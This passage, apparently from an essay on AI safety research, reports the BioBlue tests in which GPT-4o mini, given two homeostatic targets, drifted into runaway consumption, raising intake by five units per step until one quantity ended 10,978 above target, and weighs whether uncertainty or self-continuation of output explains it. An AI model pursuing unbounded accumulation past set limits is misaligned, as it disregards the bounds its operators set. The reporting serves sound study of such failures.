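In the worst run with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept one quantity close to its target of 100 but finished with the other 10,978 above target. From step 31 the model consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions it kept raising the amount by five until it was consuming 325 at a time. Two other runs started well but ended 227 and 131 above target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often models drifted into unlimited accumulation, and some runs stayed on target to the end. The numbering of their annotated examples suggests that at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two targets had some fault, but that count includes milder faults.

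*BioBlue* suggests that a model may fall back on unlimited maximisation when it is uncertain or confused. If so, this would be a direct case of uncertainty making an agent acquisitive. But a maximiser with an unlimited supply had no reason to increase its consumption in steps of five when it could have asked for a million units at once. The steady sequence looks more like a model continuing its own recent output, which *BioBlue* also offers as an explanation. The abstract of a later version favours that explanation too, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives.

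Both models were small and are now well out of date. By July 2026, Pihlakas's research group, Three Laws, had listed posts that included an agenda for training models on goals with diminishing returns, but no repeat of these tests on newer models.
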